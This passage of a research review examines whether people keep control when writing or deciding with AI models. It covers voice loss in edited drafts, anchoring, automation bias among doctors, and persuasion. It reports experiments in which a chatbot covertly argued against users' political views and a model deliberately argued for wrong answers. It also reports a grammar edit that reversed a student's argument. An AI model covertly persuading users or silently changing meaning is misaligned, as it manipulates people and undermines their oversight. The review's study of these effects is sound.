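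Companies could make varied answers easier to get by adding instructions that users don't see, as Schaeffer and colleagues suggest, or by changing how they train models. *PRISM* (2026) describes a training method that gives direct control over how varied a model's answers are, which existing methods rarely allow.

Variety gives users more control only if they choose among the answers. The supporter of the new tax in the first section, for example, wanted an opinion piece with a stance of 90 and got one at 69. If the model offers five drafts with stances of 55, 62, 69, 76 and 83, the supporter can pick the last one, which is within 7 points of the goal. If all five drafts fall between 67 and 71, choosing barely helps. If the supporter reads only the first draft, the more varied model could just as easily give them a 55 as an 83.

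## Do writers keep their own meaning and voice?

Writers who let a model draft or rewrite their text usually lose part of their voice, and sometimes the meaning changes too. In a 2026 experiment, people edited a model's drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, and their edits made the drafts sound more like their own writing. A computer measure of style still placed the edited texts closer to the model's writing than to the writers' own, yet the writers felt that these texts represented them as well as the ones they had written alone. Writers seem to preserve the most when they plan a piece and make the final changes themselves, but the best evidence for this comes from one study of short stories with an old model.

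### Do essays lose their point of view?

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of these people, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini, a small model, to use however they liked. Before analysing the results, the researchers divided the 55 into 28 light users and 27 heavy users. The light users said the model had written less than 40% of their essay, and their chat transcripts supported this.

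GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without a model. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unassisted essays were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be.

Abdulhai and colleagues take this to mean that essays written by the model fail to convey what users actually think. The experiment can't establish that, because participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, and might have written neutral essays without it. The researchers also asked participants beforehand about AI and their writing habits, but not about their views on money and happiness, so we can't tell which essays misrepresented the people who submitted them.

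Compared with people who wrote without a model, heavy users rated their essays as less creative (by about 0.5 standard deviations, judging from the reported test statistics) and much less in their own voice (by about 1.4). But they were about as satisfied with the result.

Light users' essays resembled the unassisted ones in both these ratings and their embeddings. Their ideas may still have come from the model, because the 40% threshold counts only text. One light user asked how money leads to happiness, and the model listed basic needs, less stress, new experiences and freedom. The user then wrote an essay making the same points.

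### What happens when the model only edits?

Writing the first draft yourself doesn't necessarily protect your meaning and voice. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received feedback from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues later gave the same drafts and feedback to three small models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) to compare the students' revisions with the models'.

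The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in the same direction. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%. The students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models also used more positive and more negative words.

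The models made large changes when told to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". The researchers call this condition "minimal edits", but the prompt isn't a request for minimal edits, so the result doesn't show that models ignore people who ask them to change as little as possible.

Asking the models to revise only for grammar is a fairer test, and the average change was small. On one embedding measure, the essays shifted by 0.010 to 0.013 when the models received only the draft. The shift was about three times as large for Gemini and GPT (0.033 and 0.042) when they also received the expert's feedback. That feedback covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so it conflicted with the grammar-only instruction. Someone who wants only the grammar fixed would probably do better to leave other comments out of the request.

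Even when the average change is small, a single edit can contain a serious mistake. One student wrote that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America wasn't ready. A student who only skimmed the new version could easily miss this side effect.

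### What changed in scientific peer reviews?

Professionals might be more careful with their own judgements. To check, Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major AI conference. They chose about 9,000 papers that each had one review classified as human-written and one classified as AI-written by the detector Pangram. A model then picked out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review. The table converts some of the results into shares of reviews.

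| Point raised | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Relevance, as a strength | 10% | 7% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |
| Generalization, as a weakness | 11% | 18% |

The AI reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 out of 10 compared with 4.13. The paper's abstract reports a gap of a full point, but these averages differ by 0.3.

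Emi (2025) argues in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that reviewers who use AI are letting it judge the papers, because their scores wouldn't differ from other reviewers' if AI only reworded their opinions. But the scores could also differ because lenient or hurried reviewers are more likely to use AI. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), models reviewing ICLR papers by themselves gave average scores of 6.8 to 7.9, compared with 4.3 from people. Reviews that people submitted with AI had scores much closer to the human average. Perhaps many reviewers chose the score themselves and let the model supply the reasons, which would explain why the criteria changed more than the scores.

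The scores in AI reviews were also less informative. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared scores with the conference's final decisions on papers that had both human and AI reviews. When a random accepted paper was paired with a random rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%. The people making the decisions may have given less weight to reviews that looked AI-written, which could explain part of the gap.

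It isn't clear how many of these reviews AI wrote from scratch. For a sample of about 600 papers, Pangram's detector classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and 32% as human text refined by AI. With *Sem-Detect* (2026), another detector, the figures were 5% and 61%. Emi reports that Pangram almost never mistakes human reviews from 2022 for AI writing, but that doesn't show how well it separates generated reviews from heavily edited ones. This distinction matters because a model that writes the whole review replaces the reviewer's opinion, while one that edits a draft may distort it.

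Abdulhai and colleagues also say that the conference banned AI-generated reviews, which would have given reviewers a strong reason to be careful. ICLR's own statement requires reviewers who use AI to disclose it and take responsibility for the result. Emi says that having AI write an entire review could still violate the conference's code of ethics.

### Can people edit a draft until it sounds like them?

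Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested this with 81 people and published their hypotheses in advance. Participants chose kinds of writing where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apology letters. They wrote some texts alone. For others, they listed the details they wanted to include, and o4-mini, a 2025 model, wrote a draft for them to edit.

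The researchers measured style with embeddings from a program trained to recognize texts by the same author. Editing moved the drafts' style towards the participants' unassisted writing (g = 0.55, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.71) and away from the model's (g = 0.41). But the edited texts were still much closer to the model's writing than to the participants' own (g = 1.43, 1.32 to 1.55).

Editing can make a draft more like the writer's own writing and still leave it closer to the model's. Suppose a draft has a similarity of 0.80 to the model's writing and 0.50 to the writer's, and after editing the scores are 0.74 and 0.56.

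Participants edited the drafts in personal ways, such as changing "cozy" to "comfortable", switching to British spelling or cutting "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Some added clichés of their own. These changes moved a text closer to its editor's style than to other participants' styles, so people were doing more than making the drafts sound generally human. However, each person's edited texts were closer in style to other people's edited texts than to that person's unassisted writing (g = 1.14), because everyone left some of the model's style in place.

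The study may underestimate how much of their own style people recovered by editing, because it compared different kinds of text. For instance, it might compare an edited apology letter with unassisted wedding vows. Participants also used made-up details and knew that nobody would receive the letters. They might edit more carefully before a real wedding.

### Feeling in control and being in control

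Participants rated the edited drafts as representing their personal style just as well as the texts they had written alone (g = 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.19). These ratings correlated only weakly with the computer's measure (r = 0.24).

Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. People may notice well-known signs of AI writing, such as "delve", and miss less obvious ones. Or the program may detect habits that people don't consider part of their style. If someone doesn't care how often they use commas, a letter where the model chose the commas can still say what they wanted in a way they like.

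The study's results fit both explanations. Under either one, a writer's sense of authenticity shows that they accept the text, but it is a poor measure of how much they shaped it. They might have accepted a quite different draft just as readily, in which case what they sent depended on which draft the model produced.

Asking people whether they felt in control has a similar problem, because a person can be free to reject every suggestion and still accept nearly all of them. In *From Use to Oversight*, writers said they felt in control because they could decide when to ask for a suggestion and could ignore it. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, even people who kept a lot of the model's text described adapting it to their own voice and felt a sense of ownership.

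Self-reports have some value, since the heavy users in the essay experiment noticed that their essays didn't sound like them. Baumler's participants may have felt differently because they had worked on the drafts specifically to make them personal. A better test of control would record writers' intentions beforehand, as with homogenization, and have someone who knows the writer judge the letter.

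### Does it help to ask the model to keep your voice?

Asking a model to preserve a writer's voice helps only partly, even with leading models. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) gave 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories, to three leading models from early 2026. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, and another asked it to preserve "the author's voice and emotional tone". The study measured 13 features of style, such as word length, contractions and commas. The table shows the average change in these features, in standard deviations.

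| Model | Preserve meaning | Preserve voice | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 0.97 | 33% |

The choice of model mattered more than the wording of the request. Even with the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 changed the stories less than the other two models did when asked to preserve the author's voice.

With the ordinary prompt, all three models made the stories more formal. They used longer and more varied words, more commas and dashes, and fewer first-person pronouns such as "I" and "my". Asking them to preserve the author's voice roughly halved the increases in word length and emotional language and, on average, almost eliminated the loss of contractions. But it reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and of small words such as "the" by only about 10 to 15%. A more specific request, such as "keep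 my contractions and don't remove 'I'", might work better, but the study didn't test one.

Stories rewritten with the ordinary prompt kept little of their distinctive style. A program that compared style correctly matched a rewritten story to its original among the 300 in 14.3% of cases for GPT-5.4, 1.7% for Claude and 1.0% for Gemini, compared with 0.3% expected by chance.

The content survived better, with an average similarity in meaning between originals and rewrites of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of stories. But a score like this can miss important changes, since reversing "perks" and "cons" barely alters a text's vocabulary. The models also used words such as "because" less often and phrases such as "looking back" more often, even when asked to preserve the author's voice. Someone describing a painful breakup as it unfolded could therefore sound as if they had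 already made sense of it.

The study has no human editors for comparison. Anyone asked to improve a rambling Reddit post would change its style, so we can't tell how much of the change was excessive. The 2021 students provide a rough comparison, but they were revising their own work.

### Do people contribute more when originality pays?

The incentives study also tested whether a bonus makes people move further from the model's first suggestions. Besides the 200 story writers described earlier, 400 people wrote a pitch for a digital camera, half of them with AI. In both experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to earn a bonus for either originality or technical quality.

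Among people writing with AI, the originality bonus made the pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The effect on the stories was in the same direction but not statistically significant. People also kept less of the model's text with the originality bonus. In the pitches, a median of 67% of short phrases came from the model, compared with 87% with the quality bonus. The pitches written for originality scored slightly lower on technical quality and were still less varied than those written without AI.

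The bonus may not explain the whole difference, because being told to stand out might have had some effect even without money. In the story experiment, the instructions for the originality group also included "Find your voice", while the other group imagined a writing class in which they wanted an A.

Editing seems to have helped more than prompting. Story writers in the originality group spent up to 50% more time on their prompts, but their stories didn't become correspondingly more varied. Longer prompts may still make people feel that a text is theirs. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) cites earlier research in which requiring more input from writers partly offset their loss of ownership.

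People who kept less of the model's text wrote stories about as varied as those written without AI. Avoiding its drafts doesn't explain this, since 91% of the people who wrote stories with AI requested at least one complete draft. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text. They may have had other goals, such as saving time, but this is another reason to doubt that practice with AI automatically gives people more control.

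### When should the writer step in?

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, an October 2026 study, tested which stage of writing most needs a person. Each story went through a plan, a first draft, and two rounds of review and revision, with a different contributor at each step. GPT-4 Turbo filled every role for some stories, and a person took over one role for others. The table shows how much the final stories differed from others on the same topic. For comparison, stories written entirely by people averaged 0.53 and those written entirely by the model averaged 0.19.

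| The person's role | Diversity of final stories |
|---|---|
| Revising | 0.40 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the first draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |

Stories with a human plan and stories with a human first draft started out about equally varied. After the model revised them twice, the stories with a human draft had lost almost twice as much variety as those with a human plan (0.076 compared with 0.04). The people who wrote drafts had worked from the model's plan, so much of what they added was probably wording and detail. The model mostly paraphrased when it revised, which would replace a writer's phrasing but keep the plot from a human plan.

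Human reviewers had little effect because the model often ignored their advice. Human revisers edited last, so their changes stayed. Stories with human revisers received the lowest average creativity rating of the four groups (4.54 out of 7, compared with 5.33 for stories with human reviewers), but the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

People in all four roles felt they had contributed about equally, although the reviewers had almost no visible effect on the text. Participants answered before seeing what the model did next, so they couldn't tell how much their contributions had affected the result.

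The study had only 23 to 29 stories per role, and it recruited people separately for each role instead of assigning them at random. It also used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, and a current one might follow a reviewer's advice more closely. Above all, nobody checked whether the final story was the one the planner had in mind.

### Which habits are worth adopting?

The evidence is strongest for editing a model's draft by hand, which restores only part of the writer's style. There is also fairly strong evidence that asking a model to preserve your voice reduces the change in style, since this worked with all three models on the same stories. However, this evidence doesn't show that the request protects your meaning.

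Asking only for grammar corrections changes a text much less than asking for a rewrite, at least with small models. Comparing the original and corrected versions line by line is still worthwhile, because a single changed word can reverse an argument. Using the model only for advice also seems safe, but the evidence is weaker because the light users in the essay experiment chose to work that way.

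Many writers compromise by drafting first and letting the model polish the result. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of people writing messages of support to others with mental health problems, one participant who worked this way called the collaboration "about a 50-50 effort". Others, who had edited the model's text, felt they were cleaning up after it. But in the story experiment, the model's later revisions removed much of the variety that human drafts had added. So although drafting first feels most like authorship, it may preserve less of the writer's work than it seems to, unless the writer also makes the final changes.

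The changes to look for depend on the kind of writing. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, a 2025 study of what writers want to own, found that academic and non-fiction writers cared most about their content, and fiction writers about their style and voice. A scientist may be happy with the model's sentences as long as every claim is still correct, but a novelist could lose their voice even if the plot stays the same.

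## Does seeing the model's answer first pull people's judgement towards it?

People's judgement tends to move towards a model's answer once they have seen it, even when the answer is wrong. In a November 2026 experiment, 48% of students gave up a correct answer they had been very sure of after a chatbot argued against it, although the chatbot had argued for the wrong answer on all four earlier questions. Experts usually resist wrong advice better than novices, but how much better varies greatly between studies. Following a model isn't necessarily a mistake, because its answer may be better than the person's own.

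### How to measure the pull

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 to stop at either 10 or 65. After seeing the spin, participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%, as Collins (2025) recounts in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*.

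The anchoring index divides the difference between the two groups' answers by the difference between their anchors:

anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tests whether language models are prone to anchoring, gives about 0.49 as the usual index for people.

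The index compares groups. To see how far advice moves one person, researchers record a first judgement, show the advice and ask again:

weight on advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Suppose an estate agent values a house at $400,000, sees a model's estimate of $500,000 and settles on $430,000. The agent has moved $30,000 of the $100,000 gap, so the weight on advice is 0.3. The final judgement is 0.7 × the agent's own estimate + 0.3 × the model's, which has the same form as the toy formula in the first section. The measure doesn't work when the advice matches the first judgement. It also doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, where researchers usually count how many people switch their answer.

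### Is it a bias to follow good advice?

Collins objects that much of what researchers call anchoring to AI is sensible use of information. For example, he criticises a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that an AI model was 85% accurate, although its accuracy in the main task was only around 60%. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers who didn't, and the researchers took this as evidence of anchoring bias. But the workers could have avoided this only by ignoring advice they had good reason to trust. Those who saw the predictions also did much better than the others when the AI was right.

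A calculation supports his point. Suppose a worker is 60% sure that a student will pass, and the AI predicts a fail. If the AI is right 85% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the worker's, the chance of a fail is

(0.4 × 0.85) / (0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.15) = 0.79

so the worker should switch. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the same formula gives 0.5, and either answer is equally good. The workers may therefore have reasoned well from a false claim about the AI.

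Showing people a random number is the clearest test of bias, because the number gives them no reason to move their judgement towards it. Showing them advice that researchers know to be wrong tests how much harm the pull can do, but not whether people should have known better. In both cases, recording people's judgement beforehand helps researchers tell who changed their minds and who already agreed.

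Bias is also different from a lack of control. Someone who sensibly adopts a good model's answer every time makes no error of reasoning, but that answer still determines the outcome.

### A random number and a model's answer

In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, tested whether a model protects people from random anchors (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). In the test, 3,793 adults in the UK and the US estimated how many babies are born in the US each day. They first said whether the answer was above or below a number, either 100 or 50,000, which they were told was random. One group had no model. A second could ask an assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a third had to see the assistant's advice before answering, and a fourth had a version that asked questions to make them reflect and gave no answers.

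| Help available | Difference in median estimate between the two anchors | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 23,600 | 0.47 |
| Assistant on request | 9,600 | 0.19 |
| Assistant's advice before answering | 800 | 0.02 |
| Assistant that prompted reflection | 19,600 | 0.39 |

These figures come from BIT's regression results. In its chart, the difference for people who saw the advice is about 2,000, which would make the index 0.04. Either way, the random number had almost no effect on people who saw the advice.

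They probably relied on the model's answer instead. The regression implies median estimates of about 8,800 and 9,700 for the two anchors, both close to the true figure of about 9,900. If the model had given everyone 30,000 as its answer, the index might have been just as low, but the estimates would have been badly wrong. A low anchoring index for one number can therefore mean that people relied heavily on another.

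The assistant's advice made another bias worse. One question offered a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included the print edition. Some people also saw a decoy, which cost as much as the expensive option but didn't include online access. The decoy reduced the share choosing the cheap subscription by about 10 percentage points without the assistant and by about 30 with its advice. When BIT tested the assistant, its answer identified the decoy as a sales trick but still recommended the expensive subscription that the decoy was meant to sell.

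All these results have a serious weakness. Only 70% of the people who had to see the advice finished the survey, compared with 94% of those without a model. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, this difference in dropout could greatly reduce or reverse some of the anchoring results.

### Experts who started from the model's labels

A model's suggestions can also influence experts on tasks with no single right answer. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to identify topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, mostly grouped or removed those topics, and finished with 12. The two who worked without suggestions finished with 27.

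All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these, including policing and surveillance, didn't appear in the model's list in any form. These five took up only a small part of the interviews, but the experts firmly defended including policing and surveillance. If everyone had started from the model's list, they might never have discussed that topic.

In the next stage, each expert used the final list to label one interview without suggestions and another with them. On a scale where 0% is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement with GPT-4 averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. They also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. Many people read at about that speed, so the experts can't have spent much time considering other labels.

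Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts. That is plausible, but there was no answer key, so some suggestions may have corrected oversights. The evidence is also weaker than you would expect from their tiny p-value, because they treated about 176 paragraphs as separate observations although only four people labelled them. In all four interviews, agreement was higher when the experts saw suggestions, which would happen one time in 16 if suggestions had no effect.

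### What people do when the advice is wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded people's first judgements and then gave them advice known to be right or wrong. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence. GPT-4.5 then advised them on five of the questions. Its advice on the first four was always right for some students and always wrong for others.

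The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. On this question, the model always argued for the wrong answer. Some students talked to it for up to five minutes, while others saw only a line calling the wrong answer "the correct answer". The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
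|---|---|---|
| Conversation, students learned the right answers as they went | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare answer, students learned the right answers as they went | 25% | 6% |
| Bare answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

By the team's formula for guessing, only 2 or 3% of students this confident would have switched by chance, so even seeing the answer alone swayed some of them. Overall, the switching rate was 42% after a conversation with the model and 17% after seeing only its answer. Most of the influence therefore seems to come from the model's arguments rather than from seeing its answer.

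Without feedback, students couldn't distinguish a model that was always right from one that was always wrong, or at least didn't act on the difference. They had reason to listen to the model, though. The questions were so hard that students in the first two experiments got only 49% right, no better than guessing, and a capable model would usually do better. The instructions also didn't include a warning that this one might be arguing for wrong answers on purpose.

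Students' existing knowledge gave them some protection. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, which was about a question they had answered confidently, the model corrected 84% of the students who were wrong and misled 57% of those who were right. On the questions they were least sure about, where they most needed advice, the model was no more persuasive when it argued for the right answer than when it argued for a wrong one.

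GPT-4.5 was instructed to be as persuasive as possible, and the participants were mostly psychology students with little at stake. An ordinary assistant that makes an unintentional mistake might be easier to resist. But in the fourth experiment, people trusted the model more than they trusted human advisers (83% compared with 65%), so being argued with doesn't fully explain the model's persuasiveness.

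### How much does expertise protect people?

Medicine provides the best evidence on automation bias among experts, because researchers can give doctors wrong advice about invented or past cases without harming patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

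Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and some estimates were deliberately wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors examined brain scans in which an AI system had marked harmless features as possible aneurysms.

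| Study and measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: mammograms rated correctly, with correct and then wrong suggestions | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Atman: right next step for the patient, with correct and then wrong estimates | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |
| Aneurysms: scans rated as clear, without AI and then with false findings | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

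Experience helped in all three studies, but by very different amounts. In the mammogram study, wrong suggestions reduced the number of correct ratings by about 75% among the least experienced radiologists and about 45% among the most experienced. The middle group did almost as badly as the least experienced, with its share of correct ratings falling from 81.3% to 24.8%. In the other two studies, the accuracy of the most experienced doctors barely fell.

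How the studies presented the cases may explain part of the difference. Atman's residents read descriptions in which someone had already interpreted the images, so a well-trained resident could see that a low risk estimate didn't fit the findings. The advanced residents noticed this and gave the wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, while the early-stage residents gave them 3. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret the images themselves, and an ambiguous shadow is easier to see as whatever the AI suggests. The samples were also small, with only ten residents at each level in Atman's study, so chance could explain some of the difference.

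The first two rows may exaggerate the harm, because they compare wrong advice with correct advice. A beginner who does well with correct suggestions may partly be copying them, and would have done worse alone. The aneurysm study avoids this problem by comparing the same doctors with and without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a larger study of 223 health professionals, which also found that wrong advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved unaided.

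Language models can mislead qualified doctors too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

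The errors affected only half the cases, so if the physicians did equally well on the rest, they lost about 28 points on the cases with wrong advice. Using the model was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The training clearly wasn't enough, though the trial can't show whether it helped, because everyone had it.

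### Can people rely on a model too little?

Collins argues that people more often give AI advice too little weight than too much. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. If the AI is the better one, people must be overruling it when it is right.

A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, seems to fit this argument. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed invented cases, some using only conventional resources and others also using a language model. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

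However, the physicians had to type their own questions, so some of them may never have seen the model's best answer. If so, they lost most of the model's benefit when they wrote their questions, as people did in the Oxford medical trial, and they might have given its advice a reasonable amount of weight. A test for anchoring has to show participants the model's answer, not just give them access to the model.

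The two complaints are compatible, because the same doctor can dismiss a correct diagnosis one day and accept a wrong one the next. People need to follow good advice more often than bad advice, and even skilled people may not be much good at this. Alibaba's best customer service agents, for example, used suggestions that matched the customer's problem only slightly more often than those that didn't.

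### Assistants with opinions

A model can also influence opinions, where there is no correct answer to check against. *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reported an early experiment in which this happened. Choi and colleagues quote the paper's warning that models which produce some views more often than others "may persuade their users". A writing assistant can do this without arguing for a view. If it finishes the sentence "Social media is good because…" with a plausible reason, the writer may accept the suggestion to save time and later remember the reason as their own.

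More recent studies have mostly used conversations, and they disagree about whether a model can influence people without being told to. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model's own political leaning had no detectable effect when it was just giving information, but the model was persuasive when told to argue for a side. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), where people talked to models aloud, every version of the model changed opinions, including a non-directive one. The studies differ in topic as well as format, so we can't tell whether voice explains the different results.

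A summary can also affect a decision without recommending anything. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that models changed the sentiment of the original text in about 26% of cases. People were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. Someone who reads only the summary would not be able to notice the change.

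### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people to test whether small nudges from a chatbot they used every day could gradually change their politics. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

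Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Because people can choose not to have such a conversation, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

The effect of the open conversation might shrink within a few weeks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained after a month. If the 21-point effect faded at the same rate, 8 or 9 points would be left, still far more than the effect of the hidden arguments.

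The small effect doesn't prove that people resist hidden arguments. Most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot often, so the hidden arguments had few chances to come up. The study is therefore a realistic test of one political topic, but a poor guide to topics that come up every day. A programmer who asks the same assistant for technical advice 20 times a day, for instance, gives it far more opportunities to favour one tool.

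The result fits other evidence that persuasion depends on giving people a lot of relevant information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that models were more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because they could supply more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match a model limited to human speed and length. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much when it only supplied facts as when it was trying to persuade, but its effect was much weaker when it had to argue without evidence. A chatbot that has to hide what it is doing can't present a long, well-supported case.

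In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that models are persuasive in experiments, but that there is still no sign of this in the real world. This is somewhat reassuring about politics, where people encounter many competing messages, but less so about a diagnosis or a contract, where the model may give the only second opinion they get.

### What reduces the pull, and what does it cost?

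The most obvious remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the model's, but they can still change their minds afterwards. All of Jones's students had committed to an answer first, and 48% of those in the worst case still switched. Every group did this, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

Delaying the advice, or giving people longer to consider it, might also help. Rastogi and colleagues gave people between 10 and 25 seconds for each prediction, and those with the most time were more likely to reject the AI's wrong answers, though Collins points out that the result was barely significant. In Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, the versions that made people less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow correct advice, so overall performance hardly changed.

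Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. Suppose people disagree with a model on 100 two-choice questions, and a delay makes them follow correct advice 80% of the time instead of 90%, and wrong advice 40% of the time instead of 60%. If the model is right on 80 of the questions, the number of correct final answers falls from 80 to 76. If it is right on only 40, the number rises from 60 to 68. With these figures, the delay increases the number of correct answers only when the model is right on less than two thirds of these questions.

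In BIT's experiment, prompts to reflect didn't significantly reduce the effect of the random number, and 35% of the people who received them dropped out, compared with 6% of those without a model. Those who finished typically took almost ten minutes instead of six. However, the prompts made people's answers to two similar moral dilemmas more consistent, so they may be more useful for working out one's values than for estimating a fact.

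Warnings and labels seem to do little. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the model would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment in which labels didn't change how persuasive the messages were, although most people believed the labels. Explanations aren't dependable either, since they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations (*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*). Teaching is more promising. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit from a short lesson, though the physicians in Pakistan were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training.

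Feedback had the largest effect. When Jones and colleagues showed students the right answer after each conversation, the share misled by a consistently wrong model was 21%, compared with 48% without feedback. But for many decisions, people get this feedback too late or not at all. A doctor may not learn for months whether a scan was clear, and someone who takes a model's career advice never finds out how the alternative would have gone.

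Feedback also has a drawback when the model is usually right. Among students whose model had given four correct answers, 67% of those who had received feedback confirming this accepted its first wrong answer, compared with 38% of those without feedback. They had good reason to trust the model, so occasional errors from a reliable model may be the hardest to catch.

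## Do these findings support claims that a human is in control?

The findings support the claim that a person can often set the goal of an AI system's work and refuse the result. They don't support the stronger claim that a person who approves an AI's output has understood it and would have caught a serious mistake. Overseers who know the subject do better, but many still follow wrong advice. Someone who checks outputs one at a time also can't see that the outputs are becoming more alike. In early 2026, experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approval about twice as often as new users did, and also interrupted it more. They may have learned where to look or become complacent.

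### What the claims promise

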